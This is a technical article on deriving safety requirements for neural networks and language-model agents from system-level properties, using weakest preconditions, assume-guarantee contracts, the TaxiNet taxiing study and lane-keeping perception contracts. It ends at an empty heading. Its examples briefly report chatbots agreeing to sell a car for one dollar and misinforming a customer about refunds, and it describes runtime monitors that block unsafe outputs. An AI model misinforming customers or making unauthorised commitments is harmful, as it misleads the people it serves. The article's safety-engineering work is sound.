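# Deriving requirements for learned components from the safety of the surrounding system

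## What does it mean to derive a component's requirement from the system's safety?

Deriving a component's requirement from the system's safety means starting with something the whole system must never do, treating every other part as fixed, and working out what the component must do to prevent it. Programmers have reasoned this way about ordinary code since the late 1960s. People who build systems around trained neural networks have adopted the method because these networks come without a specification of which outputs are correct for which inputs. For example, a developer who trains a network to find pedestrians in camera images supplies labelled examples and a training procedure. Nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, which is the main reason to train a network for the task.

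In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) asked how to specify a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, and judged that for some tasks writing a specification may be impossible. They advised specifying the whole vehicle instead. The requirement "Keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to formalise and does not mention any learned component.

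Language models raise the same difficulty. In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) distinguish describing what a task should achieve from describing how to check a solution, and observe that prompts in everyday language often leave both vague. In one of their examples, a Chevrolet customer-service chatbot agreed to sell a late-model car for one dollar. Nobody could have listed the right reply to every message a customer might type, but the remedy they suggest, a rule that no offer may fall below a set price, takes one line.

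Even with a goal for the whole system, engineers must still decide whether a particular network is good enough to put in the car. For testing, Seshia and colleagues proposed that engineers infer a "likely specification" of the component from observed behaviour. Derivation instead uses the distance rule and the braking code to compute what the recogniser has to deliver.

### The vocabulary

A *learned component* is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training, such as a vision network or a language model. The *surrounding system* is everything else that decides the outcome: conventional code, tools, controllers, and the physical or social environment as the engineers have modelled it. The *interface* is the set of values that pass between the two and can appear in a requirement. A *trace* is the sequence of interface events in one run of the system. For a language model that acts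 through software tools, the events in Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo's *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) are the model's tool calls and outputs, the tools' replies, and the model's inputs.

In 1977, Leslie Lamport distinguished *safety properties*, which state that something bad never happens, from *liveness properties*, which state that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as a set of executions. A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy the property. It is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch has some continuation that satisfies the property. "The shop never refunds more than the customer paid" is a safety property. "Every valid claim is eventually paid" is a liveness property, because a claim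 that is still unpaid after any finite wait could be paid later.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A requirement that mixes the two, such as paying valid claims without ever overpaying, can be split into parts that need different kinds of proof. Backward reasoning works especially well for the safety part, because a violation happens at a definite moment and an analyst can check which value crossed the interface just before it.

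### A refund, one step back

Suppose a shop's support agent consists of a language model and a short program, called the *scaffold*. The scaffold passes the customer's message to the model, reads a proposed refund amount from the output, and pays it. The customer paid p, and the total refunded so far is r, which starts at zero. The shop's safety property is that r ≤ p at all times.

The program records each payment with the assignment r := r + amount. What must be true beforehand for r ≤ p to be true afterwards? *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced the notation P {Q} R, which means that if P holds before program Q starts, then R holds when Q finishes. Under its axiom for assignments, whatever is to be true of a variable after the assignment must already be true of the expression on the right-hand side. Replacing r with r + amount in r ≤ p therefore gives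 the required condition, r + amount ≤ p.

Hoare's preconditions only had to be sufficient. "The amount is zero" is sufficient here too, and useless to a shop that wants to pay refunds. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, asked for the condition that is both necessary and sufficient, the *weakest precondition*, and wrote it wp(S, R) for a program S and a desired result R. For the refund:

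wp("r := r + amount", r ≤ p) = (r + amount ≤ p) = (amount ≤ p − r)

This last inequality is the *derived requirement* on the language model. If the customer paid $100 and has already been refunded $60, the model can propose a refund of at most $40. We can derive this limit without deciding what the right refund for a dented kettle is.

A requirement on each individual payment is enough to cover the whole run. At the start r is zero, so r ≤ p holds, and every payment that meets the requirement keeps it true. By induction, the total never exceeds the price, however many payments there are.

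The requirement depends on the code as well as the shop's rule. Suppose the program adds return postage s to the amount the model proposes, by running total := amount + s and then r := r + total. Dijkstra's rule for a sequence, wp("S1; S2", R) = wp(S1, wp(S2, R)), starts from the last statement. That statement is safe only if total ≤ p − r, and substituting amount + s for total gives amount + s ≤ p − r. With postage of $5, the most the model may propose drops from $40 to $35, although neither the model nor the safety property has changed. If the postage alone exceeds the remaining balance, no nonnegative amount is acceptable, and the fault is in the program.

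In Xiao and colleagues' own refund example, the policy requires prior approval and caps the refund at $42. When the agent proposes $50, their checker reports a permanent violation before any money moves. Somebody chose that cap as a constant, whereas the bound p − r follows from the property and the code and shrinks with each payment. On a $100 purchase, three refunds of $40 would each stay under a $42 cap but together exceed the price by $20. Their framework can also track running totals, so it could express the derived bound, but somebody would have to notice that the total matters, which the backward calculation shows mechanically.

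### The assume-guarantee rule

A weakest precondition describes the state just before a piece of code runs. Where two parts exchange values over a long run, the requirement has to be a condition on traces, and the standard notation is a triple with a different reading. *⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩* is true, in the definition that *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) gives, if every system that contains the component M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies the property P. The basic rule has two premises and a conclusion:

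1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩
3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩

Here "true" means that nothing is assumed, and M₁ ∥ M₂ is the two components running together. If M₁ satisfies P whenever its partner satisfies A, and M₂ satisfies A, then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P. This holds because M₂ satisfies A whatever it runs alongside, so the combined system satisfies A, and P then follows from premise 1.

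In the refund case, M₁ is the payment program, M₂ is the language model, P is r ≤ p, and A states that every proposed amount is at most p − r when it is proposed. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies the rule to vehicles, where M₁ is the controller and the vehicle's dynamics, and M₂ is a neural perception network. Deriving a requirement means finding an A that makes premise 1 true. The ideal A is the *weakest assumption*, which excludes no safe behaviour of the component. Showing that premise 2 is true is a separate task, which logicians call *discharging* the assumption.

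The rule treats its two components differently, and it does not allow circular arguments. The language model is part of the payment program's environment, and it can hardly keep its proposals under p − r unless the program reports the balance correctly. The argument stays sound if the engineers first prove that the program reports p and r correctly whatever the model does, and then use that fact when they examine the model. It would be unsound to assume that the model behaves well in order to prove that the program does, while also assuming that the program behaves well in order to prove that the model does. *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) gives a proof rule, for liveness as well as safety, for composing parts that each rest on an assumption about their environment. It also explains that such assumptions are unavoidable because no system behaves as intended in a sufficiently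 hostile environment.

Reasoning of this kind grew out of concurrent programming, where several processes run at once and can disturb each other. Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy introduced it in 1981 for processes that communicate by messages. *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (Jones, 1983) dealt with programs that share storage. It added two conditions to each specification: a *rely-condition*, which states what interference the developer may assume, and a *guarantee-condition*, which limits the interference the program may cause. Earlier methods proved the finished parts correct separately and then checked that the proofs did not clash, so people could build on a mistaken assumption before anyone discovered it. Writing the conditions down first lets each team work from its own specification. The same applies when one group trains a network and another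 writes the controller.

Bertrand Meyer brought the idea into everyday programming with the language Eiffel, and the word *contract* is still used. A contract pairs an assumption about a component's environment with a guarantee the component gives when that assumption holds. In the set notation that Xiao and colleagues use, a component fulfils the contract (A, G) if each of its behaviours is in G or outside A, so the guarantee need not hold once the environment has violated the assumption. In the shop, the model's contract would assume a correct report of p and r and guarantee amount ≤ p − r, which the program in turn assumes.

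*Contracts for system design* (Benveniste, Nickovic and colleagues, 2018) gives a general treatment of contracts for many kinds of engineered systems. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) applied assume-guarantee reasoning to autonomous systems that include neural networks. Contract theory also has an operation for deriving a component's requirement, called the *quotient*. *Pacti* (2023) defines it as an operation that takes the contract of the whole system and the contract of the existing parts, and returns the contract that the missing part must meet.

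### How a derived requirement differs from a stand-alone one

Most requirements for learned components refer to the component alone, such as that it should be accurate, as good as a human, or honest. The refund requirement neither implies any of these nor follows from any of them.

High accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for the shop's property to hold. Suppose the model agrees with an experienced clerk on 990 of 1,000 requests. The property holds if the model's other ten proposals are all below the customer's balance, but one proposal above the balance breaks it. A model that always proposes a cent less than the clerk would never agree with the clerk, yet it would never overpay as long as the clerk never does. Human-level performance doesn't guarantee the property either, since a model that matches the clerk also matches the clerk's rate of overpayment. Honesty concerns how a model's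 statements relate to what it has grounds to believe. A model could meet the requirement while giving a false reason for a $10 refund on a $40 balance, and a candid model could fail it by misreading the balance.

Vision researchers have a precisely defined stand-alone requirement called resilience. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call a network locally ε-resilient at an input x if its output stays the same, or similar, for every input less than ε away from x, on some chosen measure of distance. Resilience reduces uncertainty about what a network will do, but a network that labels every image "clear road" is resilient at every input and for every ε. Rueß and Burton accept that we need to understand much better how such properties contribute to overall safety. They want engineers to be able to compute how much resilience a given system needs, which would make resilience a derived requirement.

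Their own derivation for perception has the same form as the refund calculation. Let S be the set of states of the world that count as safe. The controller, which turns perceived situations into actions, has a weakest precondition wp(controller)(S): the set of perceived situations from which its actions keep the world in S. The requirement on the perception network is then

for every x in S, perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S)

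The network's estimate of a car's position can be wrong by any amount, as long as the controller still responds safely to it. Rueß and Burton present the scheme as an initial idea that needs testing on demanding systems, and say it will need suitable abstractions to be feasible.

The derivation leaves more unspecified for the car than for the refund example, where the program already holds p, r and the amount as numbers. In the car, x is a state of the world, the network receives an image, and no formula connects the two. The derivation determines which estimates are tolerable when a cyclist is twelve metres ahead, but not which images a cyclist at that distance produces, so part of the specification is still missing. It does remove the need to name a single correct output for every image, which saves considerable work.

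Derived requirements have a practical advantage when components change. Hoare pointed out in 1969 that a programmer may always replace a subroutine by another that meets the same criterion of correctness. A shop can likewise exchange one language model for another, and the bound p − r stays where it was. Changing the surrounding code is riskier. An old assurance about the component survives a new controller only if the new one tolerates everything the old one tolerated, that is, if

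wp(old controller)(S) ⊆ wp(new controller)(S)

Rueß and Burton print this inclusion in reverse, but the postage example shows why it must run in the direction given here. The program with postage accepts fewer amounts than the program without it, so a model that was safe with the old program can overpay with the new one.

Stand-alone requirements, unlike derived ones, can be set without knowing the surrounding system. The developer of a general-purpose language model does not know whether customers will connect it to a refund desk or a hospital's appointment book, so the developer cannot derive requirements from either system. Accuracy and honesty are worth requiring in both, but meeting those requirements is poor evidence that a particular refund desk will never overpay.

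### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether the requirement can be derived depends on the surrounding system and hardly at all on the network. The derivation needs a precise statement of the safety property and a description of the surrounding system exact enough to reason backwards through. A payment program's code is such a description, but Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even list all the variables that a model of rush-hour city traffic would need. The surrounding system may also be unsafe no matter how well the component performs. For this reason, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* first checks that the controller keeps the vehicle safe under perfect perception, to expose faults in the controller before anyone sets a requirement for the network.

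*Can engineers ensure that the requirement is met?* Writing down amount ≤ p − r is no evidence that a language model obeys it. Engineers can try to prove that a component meets its requirement, test it, or enforce the requirement during operation. Their chances of success depend heavily on what passes between the component and the rest of the system. The payment program can enforce its requirement by comparing three numbers before it pays. A car can't check its estimate of the distance to a cyclist this way, because it doesn't have the true distance. The model's inputs matter as well. If the scaffold gives the model the price p but not the earlier refunds r, then r could be anything from zero to p, and the only refund that is safe in every case is zero. A useful model could not reliably meet the requirement, even though the requirement is correct.

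*Does the system property cover what matters?* A model that proposes zero to every customer satisfies amount ≤ p − r. So does one that proposes minus $20, which the payment program would treat as a charge if nothing else stopped it. Rueß and Burton's certification scheme helps separate this question from the other two. It covers correctness (whether the system does what it should under foreseeable conditions), intent (whether its makers have properly captured what it should do), and acceptability (whether it avoids unacceptable harm). Derivation and discharge together can establish correctness with respect to a stated safety property. Intent and acceptability concern the choice of that property, which no backward calculation can check, because the calculation starts from it. Stoica and colleagues list a case in which an Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong information about whether a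 ticket qualified for a refund, and the airline eventually had to honour the erroneous policy. A limit on payments would have made no difference, because the chatbot did the harm by misinforming the customer before any program had paid out anything.

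## How is the least restrictive requirement computed?

One substitution was enough to find the refund requirement because the payment program does only one thing with the language model's output. The requirement is harder to compute for a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A vision network estimates the aircraft's position, a controller steers using that estimate, and the aircraft's movement affects the next camera image. Whether an estimate is acceptable can therefore depend on everything that came before it. If the surrounding system has finitely many states, a computer can still calculate the weakest assumption, which is the least restrictive condition on traces that keeps the system safe.

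Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer developed the algorithm for a NASA project on autonomous software and presented it in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (2002). At the time, engineers checking a component on its own had to let its environment do anything. This often produced unrealistic violations, and the engineers then had to guess at assumptions to exclude them. The algorithm instead returns one of three results: the component satisfies the property in every environment, in no environment, or in exactly those environments that meet a computed assumption.

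### The algorithm, step by step

The models are *labelled transition systems*. Each has a finite set of states, a starting state, and arrows between states, each labelled with an event. When two systems run together, an event that belongs to both happens only if both take part, so either can block it. The label τ marks an internal step, which nothing outside the system can observe or block.

Giannakopoulou and colleagues give the example of a program called the Writer, which updates a shared variable. The Writer takes a lock before every update and releases it afterwards, and only one program can hold the lock at a time. Another program, which nobody has written yet, will update the same variable. The safety property is that the two programs never update it at the same time.

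1. *Compose the known parts with an error automaton.* The error automaton is the safety property in the form of a transition system that moves to a special error state at the first violation. Running it together with the Writer and the lock gives every way a violation could come about if the other program may do anything.
2. *Hide the events outside the interface.* The Writer's own events become τ. The other program's events stay visible: taking and releasing the lock, and starting and finishing an update.
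3. *Propagate errors backwards.* If an internal step leads from some state to the error state, the other program can't prevent it, so that state counts as an error too. Suppose the other program starts updating without the lock. The Writer can still take the lock and start its own update, so the state is already an error although nothing has gone wrong yet. If the starting state becomes an error, no environment can guarantee safety.
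4. *Determinise.* After the hiding step, the same visible events may lead to several different states. Merge these into one state that stands for the whole set. If any member of the set is an error, the merged state is an error, because the other program cannot rule out the bad case.
5. *Complete with a sink.* Wherever an event has no arrow, add one to a new "sink" state in which everything is allowed. These events can never happen at that point (nobody can release a lock that nobody holds), so there is no reason to restrict them.
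6. *Remove the error state* and every arrow that leads to it. The remaining transition system is the weakest assumption.

In the example, the result is that the other program may update the variable only while it holds the lock.

Write T for the known parts, P for the property, A for the computed assumption, and ⊨ for "satisfies". The theorem is that for every environment E,

E ⊨ A if and only if E ∥ T ⊨ P

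Both directions of the proof are by contradiction. Suppose E satisfies A but the combined system violates P. Restricting the violating run to its interface events gives a trace that E can produce. A excludes exactly the traces obtained this way, so E does not satisfy A. Now suppose the combined system is safe but E can produce a trace that A excludes. Then T has a run with the same interface events that ends in a violation. T's run and E's run agree on every shared event, so they fit together into an unsafe run of the combined system.

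Determinising takes the most computation, because each new state stands for a set of old ones and the number of states can grow exponentially in the worst case. The number stayed small when Giannakopoulou and colleagues tried the algorithm on the control software of K9, an experimental Mars rover. One component, together with its locks and the property, had 426 states, and the assumption had 12. The researchers expected the assumption to require other programs to hold a lock whenever they accessed a certain variable. The computed assumption was weaker, because it did not restrict some behaviour that could never occur, such as reading a value other than the one just written. For another property, which a developer suspected the code might violate, the assumption had seven states, down from 524, and the design of the remaining software satisfied it.

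### What changes when the unknown part is a vision network

In 2023 Corina Păsăreanu, Ravi Mangal, Divya Gopinath and Huafeng Yu applied the algorithm to neural perception in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. The known part of the system (the controller and the vehicle's dynamics) and the unknown part (the camera and the network) exchange two kinds of event: the dynamics produce updates of the vehicle's true state, and the network produces estimates of that state. The analysis allows the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong, so it needs no model of the camera, the weather or the training data.

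The algorithm needed one change. In these models, a component can block a shared event by not taking part in it. That is reasonable for a program waiting for a lock, but the camera and network only read the vehicle's position and cannot stop it from changing. Under the 2002 rule, a network could output an estimate that sends the aircraft off the taxiway and still meet the requirement by not reading the new position. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore propagate errors backwards over updates of the true state as well as over internal steps. This traces the error back to the estimate that led to the bad steering command, which is the last event the network can influence. They prove the same if-and-only-if theorem for the modified algorithm. The proof relies on updates and estimates alternating, so that the perception side must always read the next position after it gives an estimate.

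### The taxiing aircraft

Their case study is an experimental system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, takes a picture of the taxiway and outputs the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and its heading relative to the line in degrees. An industrial partner supplied two safety properties: the aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the line, and it must never turn more than 35 degrees away from it. Păsăreanu (2023), in the talk *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, gave the network's average error as 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees.

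To get a finite model, the researchers divided each quantity into intervals, with three per quantity in the coarsest version. Distance 0 means left of centre, 1 means within 2.7 metres of the centreline, and 2 means right of centre. Heading 0 means roughly straight (within about 11.7 degrees), 1 means pointing left, and 2 means pointing right. In state [2][2], the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway and pointing further right. The aircraft starts at [1][0], in the centre and pointing straight.

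The controller has three commands, and each of the nine possible estimates triggers one of them:

- Estimates [0][0], [0][1] and [1][1] make the aircraft turn right.
- Estimates [0][2], [1][0] and [2][1] make it go straight.
- Estimates [1][2], [2][0] and [2][2] make it turn left.

In the model, an aircraft at [2][2] breaks the distance limit if it goes straight and the heading limit if it turns right. Only a left turn is safe, so the network must output one of the three estimates that trigger a left turn. Păsăreanu and colleagues call a rule like this a local specification:

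if the true state is [2][2], the estimate must be [1][2], [2][0] or [2][2]

Two of these three estimates are wrong, and neither does any harm. The same reasoning covers all seven states that the aircraft can reach in the model:

| True state | Safe commands | Acceptable estimates (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| [1][0] centre, straight | all three | 9 |
| [1][1] centre, pointing left | straight, right | 6 |
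| [1][2] centre, pointing right | straight, left | 6 |
| [0][0] left, straight | straight, right | 6 |
| [2][0] right, straight | straight, left | 6 |
| [0][1] left, pointing left | right | 3 |
| [2][2] right, pointing right | left | 3 |

The size of an error matters less than the command it triggers. Suppose the aircraft is 7 metres right of the line and pointing 20 degrees to the right. If the network gets the heading right but places the aircraft 2 metres left of the line, its estimate is off by 9 metres, but the controller still turns left. Suppose instead that the true values are 2.8 metres and 12 degrees, and the network outputs 2.6 metres and 11 degrees. That estimate falls in [1][0], so the controller goes straight, which is a violation in the model. This violation is partly an artefact of the coarse intervals, since a real aircraft 2.8 metres from the line has over 5 metres to spare.

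A second, simple algorithm extracts the local specifications from the error automaton that exists after step 4. For each state in which some estimates lead to the error, it collects the harmless estimates. It then looks up which true state leads there and writes a rule that pairs that true state with those estimates. A network that obeys every local specification also meets the weakest assumption. However, a network can meet the weakest assumption without obeying every local specification, because only the weakest assumption takes history into account. The two requirements are equivalent in the TaxiNet model, where each true state always allows the same estimates.

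Local specifications are convenient for testing because they apply to single images. A tester takes an image with a known true position and checks whether the network's estimate is among the acceptable ones. This check is easier to pass than one that requires the exact position. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using the same relaxed target in training, which might produce a better network, but they left that experiment for later. Their industrial partner was already using the rules to help write requirements for the network.

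The computation still works with much finer intervals. With three distance intervals, the controller and dynamics have 99 states, and the requirement on the estimates has 7. With 101 intervals, there are 303 possible estimates, and the controller and dynamics have 92,709 states. The requirement has 301 states, and a MacBook Air computed it in about 82 seconds. The requirement grows at about the same rate as the number of possible estimates, so it stays small enough to check during operation. Computing time grows faster. Going from 51 intervals to 101 roughly quadrupled the number of states in the controller and dynamics and multiplied the time by 28. If the method becomes too slow, engineers can merge estimates that the controller treats alike.

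### What happens when the interface is smaller

The rule for [2][2] uses the true state. A tester with labelled images has this, but a taxiing aircraft has only the network's estimates of it. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore computed a second requirement whose interface contains only the estimates, so that a runtime monitor can check it. The sizes above, 7 and 301, are for this second requirement.

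A "weakest" assumption is the weakest only for a particular interface. Removing events from the interface never makes the requirement weaker, and often makes it stricter, because a requirement with fewer events to refer to cannot distinguish situations where an estimate is harmless from those where it is dangerous, so it has to exclude the estimate in both. Any component that meets the requirement over the smaller interface also meets the one over the larger interface, but the reverse does not always hold.

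In the TaxiNet model, the estimates alone are enough to reconstruct the true state. The aircraft starts at a known position, each estimate triggers one command, and each command has one result, so the list of past estimates fixes the current position. The monitor's seven states correspond to the seven rows of the table. If the model were exact, a monitor like this could steer the aircraft without a camera, which shows how heavily the guarantee relies on the model of the dynamics. A real aircraft can slip on wet ground or drift in the wind, and once its position differs from the one the monitor has worked out, the monitor can let a dangerous estimate through.

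Engineers can put such uncertainty into the model, but then no useful component may be able to meet the requirement. Suppose the aircraft might start at either [0][1] or [2][2], and only a right turn is safe in one case and only a left turn in the other. A requirement over the full interface can handle this by demanding different estimates for the two true states. If the requirement covers the estimates alone, step 4 merges the two cases, and every possible estimate leads to an error in one of them, so the only component that would meet the requirement is one that never outputs anything.

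A requirement can also be empty, which means that no condition over the chosen interface makes the system safe. If the interface includes the true state, even a perfect network would not help, and the engineers have to change the controller or the vehicle. If it contains only estimates, a perfect network might still keep the aircraft safe, but nobody could establish this from the estimates alone. The engineers then need to add something to the interface, such as a reading from another sensor. Giannakopoulou and colleagues noticed in 2002 that an assumption can be useless without being empty, for example if it requires the environment to hold a lock forever. They took such results as a sign that something is wrong with the known component.

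### How often a real network breaks the requirement

Păsăreanu and colleagues considered it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet always meets its requirement, because the network is large and the camera and its surroundings are difficult to model. They proposed enforcing the requirement with a monitor that aborts at the first violation, and they estimated how often it would abort. They measured how often the network mistakes each interval for another, using 11,108 representative images. They put these frequencies into a probabilistic model of the whole system and analysed it with PRISM, a tool that computes the probability of events in such models.

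The published frequencies show how much the requirement tolerates. When the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway, the network places it there 60.2% of the time and in the centre 39.8% of the time. When the aircraft points right, the network recognises this 51.6% of the time, and outputs "straight" in 37.7% of cases and "left" in 10.7%. The model treats the two outputs as independent, so at [2][2] the estimate is completely correct with probability 0.602 × 0.516, or about 31%. The probability that it is acceptable is

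0.602 × (0.516 + 0.377) + 0.398 × 0.516 ≈ 0.74

The network's estimates in this state are therefore safe more than twice as often as they are correct, but they still break the requirement about a quarter of the time. An aircraft that starts in the centre and points straight has roughly an 8% chance of a violation by the second estimate, mainly because the network classifies a straight heading as left 30% of the time and the controller responds by turning right.

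PRISM confirmed that the aircraft never breaks either safety limit in the model while the monitor is running. It also showed that the chance of violating the requirement tends to 1 as runs get longer, though much more slowly for a more accurate version of the network than for a less accurate one. Any network with a steady error rate will have this problem. If the chance of a violation within any k consecutive estimates is at least q, the chance of no violation in n such stretches is at most (1 − q)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero for any q > 0.

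A monitor that aborts therefore replaces accidents with stoppages, and on a long enough run a stoppage is almost certain. Păsăreanu said in the talk that blocking is safe but prevents the system from operating. In Alpern and Schneider's terms, the monitor ensures the safety property but gives up the liveness property that the aircraft eventually reaches the runway. This may be acceptable for a taxiing aircraft, which can stop or hand control to the pilot. But the calculation assumes that aborting is safe, and such a monitor is no use to a system that cannot stop safely.

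The talk also described a check on the network's internal activity that flags images the network is likely to misjudge. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 passed the check, and the system would abort only after a set number of failures. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) goes further by correcting the network's estimate during operation to try to keep the system out of a given set of unsafe states. It relies on experts to choose which features of the environment the correction should account for.

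### Work since 2023

The TaxiNet study covered one network and one small deterministic model, and determined only whether the network met the requirement. Watson and colleagues (2025) returned to the taxiing aircraft in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* because of that last limit. They point out that contracts for a learned component ensure that the system is safe if the component meets them, but don't measure how safe it is otherwise. Engineers often need that measure, because a real network eventually breaks the TaxiNet requirement.

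They divide operation into scenarios, such as different lighting conditions, and give the network separate error probabilities in each. They work backwards through a sequence of scenarios to find the probability of an error, and describe this analysis as a special case of the weakest-precondition calculation. They also give proof rules that bound this probability when the order of the scenarios is not known in advance. Besides the aircraft, they applied the method to a model of an F1Tenth car, a small autonomous racing car that measures distances with a laser scanner. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses a related weakness, treating measured frequencies as exact, by using confidence intervals instead.

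*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), from another group, moves away from finite-state models. It also starts from a system-level safety property and derives a specification for the network, then splits the proof between two kinds of tool. A solver made for neural networks checks that the network meets the specification, and a person uses a general proof assistant to build a machine-checked proof that the specification makes the whole system safe. A proof assistant does not have to list every state, so the result can cover continuous physics and runs of unlimited length. However, building the proof takes human work, whereas the 2002 algorithm runs automatically.

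### Dividing a requirement between several networks

A system may have several learned components, such as a camera network and a laser-scanner network. In 2023, Păsăreanu and colleagues suggested, as a further step, splitting the computed requirement for such a system into one for each component. No published algorithm seems to do this yet, and the TaxiNet rule for [2][2] shows one reason it is difficult.

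Suppose one network estimated the distance and another the heading, and each team wanted a requirement that didn't depend on the other network's output. The acceptable pairs are [1][2], [2][0] and [2][2], while [1][0] would send the aircraft straight ahead, off the taxiway. If the distance network may output 1 or 2, the heading network has to output 2. If the heading network may output 0 or 2, the distance network has to output 2. Both divisions are safe, and neither is less restrictive than the other, so there is no weakest pair of requirements to compute. Each also rules out one acceptable pair. With the published error frequencies, 74% of estimates at [2][2] satisfy the joint rule, but only 52% satisfy the first division and 54% the second.

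*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) shows a similar loss of uniqueness in a different problem. There, the system does not exist yet, and the task is to find the weakest assumption about its environment that makes a correct system possible. In some situations there is no unique weakest assumption, and in others computing one is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The 2002 theorem avoids this because everything except one component is fixed.

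Giannakopoulou and colleagues suggested a way to divide a property among many components. Engineers would compute the assumption for one component, treat it as the property that the rest must satisfy, and repeat the calculation with the next component. They warned that the assumptions might grow during this process. The procedure also needs a model of each component it works through, which is missing when two or more components are neural networks.

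Engineers who propose a division by hand can still check whether it is correct. According to *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), a division is correct if the local contracts together are at least as strong as the contract for the whole system. The paper deals with networks of connected control systems, not neural networks, but both divisions of the [2][2] rule pass the same test.

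Recent work on learned components mostly starts with contracts supplied for the individual parts and determines what they guarantee together. *ScenicProver* (2025) combines contracts for three sensors into one contract for a car's whole perception system, and uses it to show that the car keeps its distance. *CUBICS* (2026) gives each learned component its own contract for each driving situation, and leaves evaluating combined contracts to future work.

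When several divisions are safe, engineers need another reason to choose one. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues consider several estimators that share limited computing power, and prioritize accuracy in the quantities that most affect the system's safety. The same idea could guide the choice at [2][2], where the stricter requirement would go to whichever network its developers can improve more easily.

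## How is a requirement derived when the component estimates a continuous state?

A car's distance from the middle of its lane can take any value. Control engineers use the equations of motion to work out how large an estimation error is safe at each position, rather than dividing the distance into intervals as the TaxiNet study did. They express the result as a *perception contract*, which assigns a set of estimates to each true state. The network's output must fall within that set, and the controller must be able to act safely on any estimate in it. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign developed most of the methods below. Luca Carlone of MIT told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the control module relies on well-established technology but acts on perception results that nobody can guarantee.

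### The two conditions

The system is a loop with three parts.

- *Perception*, h(x, e), turns the true state x into an estimate y. It includes the camera as well as the network. The letter e stands for conditions such as light and fog, which change the image without changing the state.
- *The controller*, g(y), turns the estimate into a command.
- *The plant*, f(x, u), is the physical vehicle. It takes the current state and a command u and gives the next state.

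One trip round the loop is therefore

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(h(xₜ, e)))

An *invariant set* R is a set of safe states that the system never leaves once it is inside. Engineers first find an R that works when the controller receives the true state, which is a well-studied problem. A perception contract for R is then a function M that assigns a set of estimates M(x) to each state and meets two conditions:

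- *Conformance:* for every x in R and every e in the chosen range of conditions, h(x, e) is in M(x).
- *Correctness:* for every x in R and every y in M(x), f(x, g(y)) is in R.

If the system starts in R, conformance ensures that the first estimate is in M(x), correctness ensures that the next state is in R, and the argument repeats for as long as the system runs. In the assume-guarantee rule, correctness is the premise about the known parts and conformance is the premise about the learned component. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general version that allows controllers with memory and a real environment more complicated than the engineers' model, provided the model can match everything the environment does.

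A solver can prove correctness because it involves only M, the controller and the plant, which are formulas and code. Conformance cannot be proved this way because nobody has a formal description of the images a given state can produce. Engineers instead measure conformance on images for which they know the true state.

### A lane with numbers

Take a lane 4 metres wide, and require the middle of the car to stay within 2 metres of the centre line. Let x be the car's offset from the centre line in metres, positive to the right. At each step the controller moves the car back by half the estimated offset, while wind and the slope of the road push it up to 0.8 metres either way:

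next x = x − y/2 + w, where |w| ≤ 0.8

Let R be the whole lane, from −2 to 2. Correctness requires |x − y/2 + w| ≤ 2 for every possible push w, which means |x − y/2| ≤ 1.2. Solving for y gives the largest correct contract:

M(x) = all y from 2x − 2.4 to 2x + 2.4

The error y − x may therefore be anything from x − 2.4 to x + 2.4. If the engineers can limit the size of the error but not its direction, the largest error they can allow is 2.4 − |x|.

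| True offset x | Acceptable estimates | Largest error allowed in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m (centre) | −2.4 to 2.4 m | 2.4 m |
| 0.5 m | −1.4 to 3.4 m | 1.9 m |
| 1 m | −0.4 to 4.4 m | 1.4 m |
| 1.5 m | 0.6 to 5.4 m | 0.9 m |
| 2 m (edge) | 1.6 to 6.4 m | 0.4 m |

The allowance at the edge is a sixth of the allowance at the centre. A requirement of 0.4 metres everywhere would be safe, but it would reject many harmless estimates in the middle of the lane. The direction of the error also matters. At the right-hand edge, an estimate 4 metres too high only makes the car steer back harder, whereas one half a metre too low can let a gust push the car out of the lane.

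The derived requirement also depends on which invariant set the engineers choose. The narrower set from −1.6 to 1.6 is also invariant when perception is perfect, and it keeps the car in its lane. This set reduces the allowance to 1.6 − |x|, so at 1 metre from the centre it falls from 1.4 metres to 0.6. If the push could reach 1.1 metres, the formula for the full lane would give −0.2 metres at the edge. A car there could leave the lane even with a perfect estimate, so the engineers would have to change the controller.

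### Why the two conditions pull against each other

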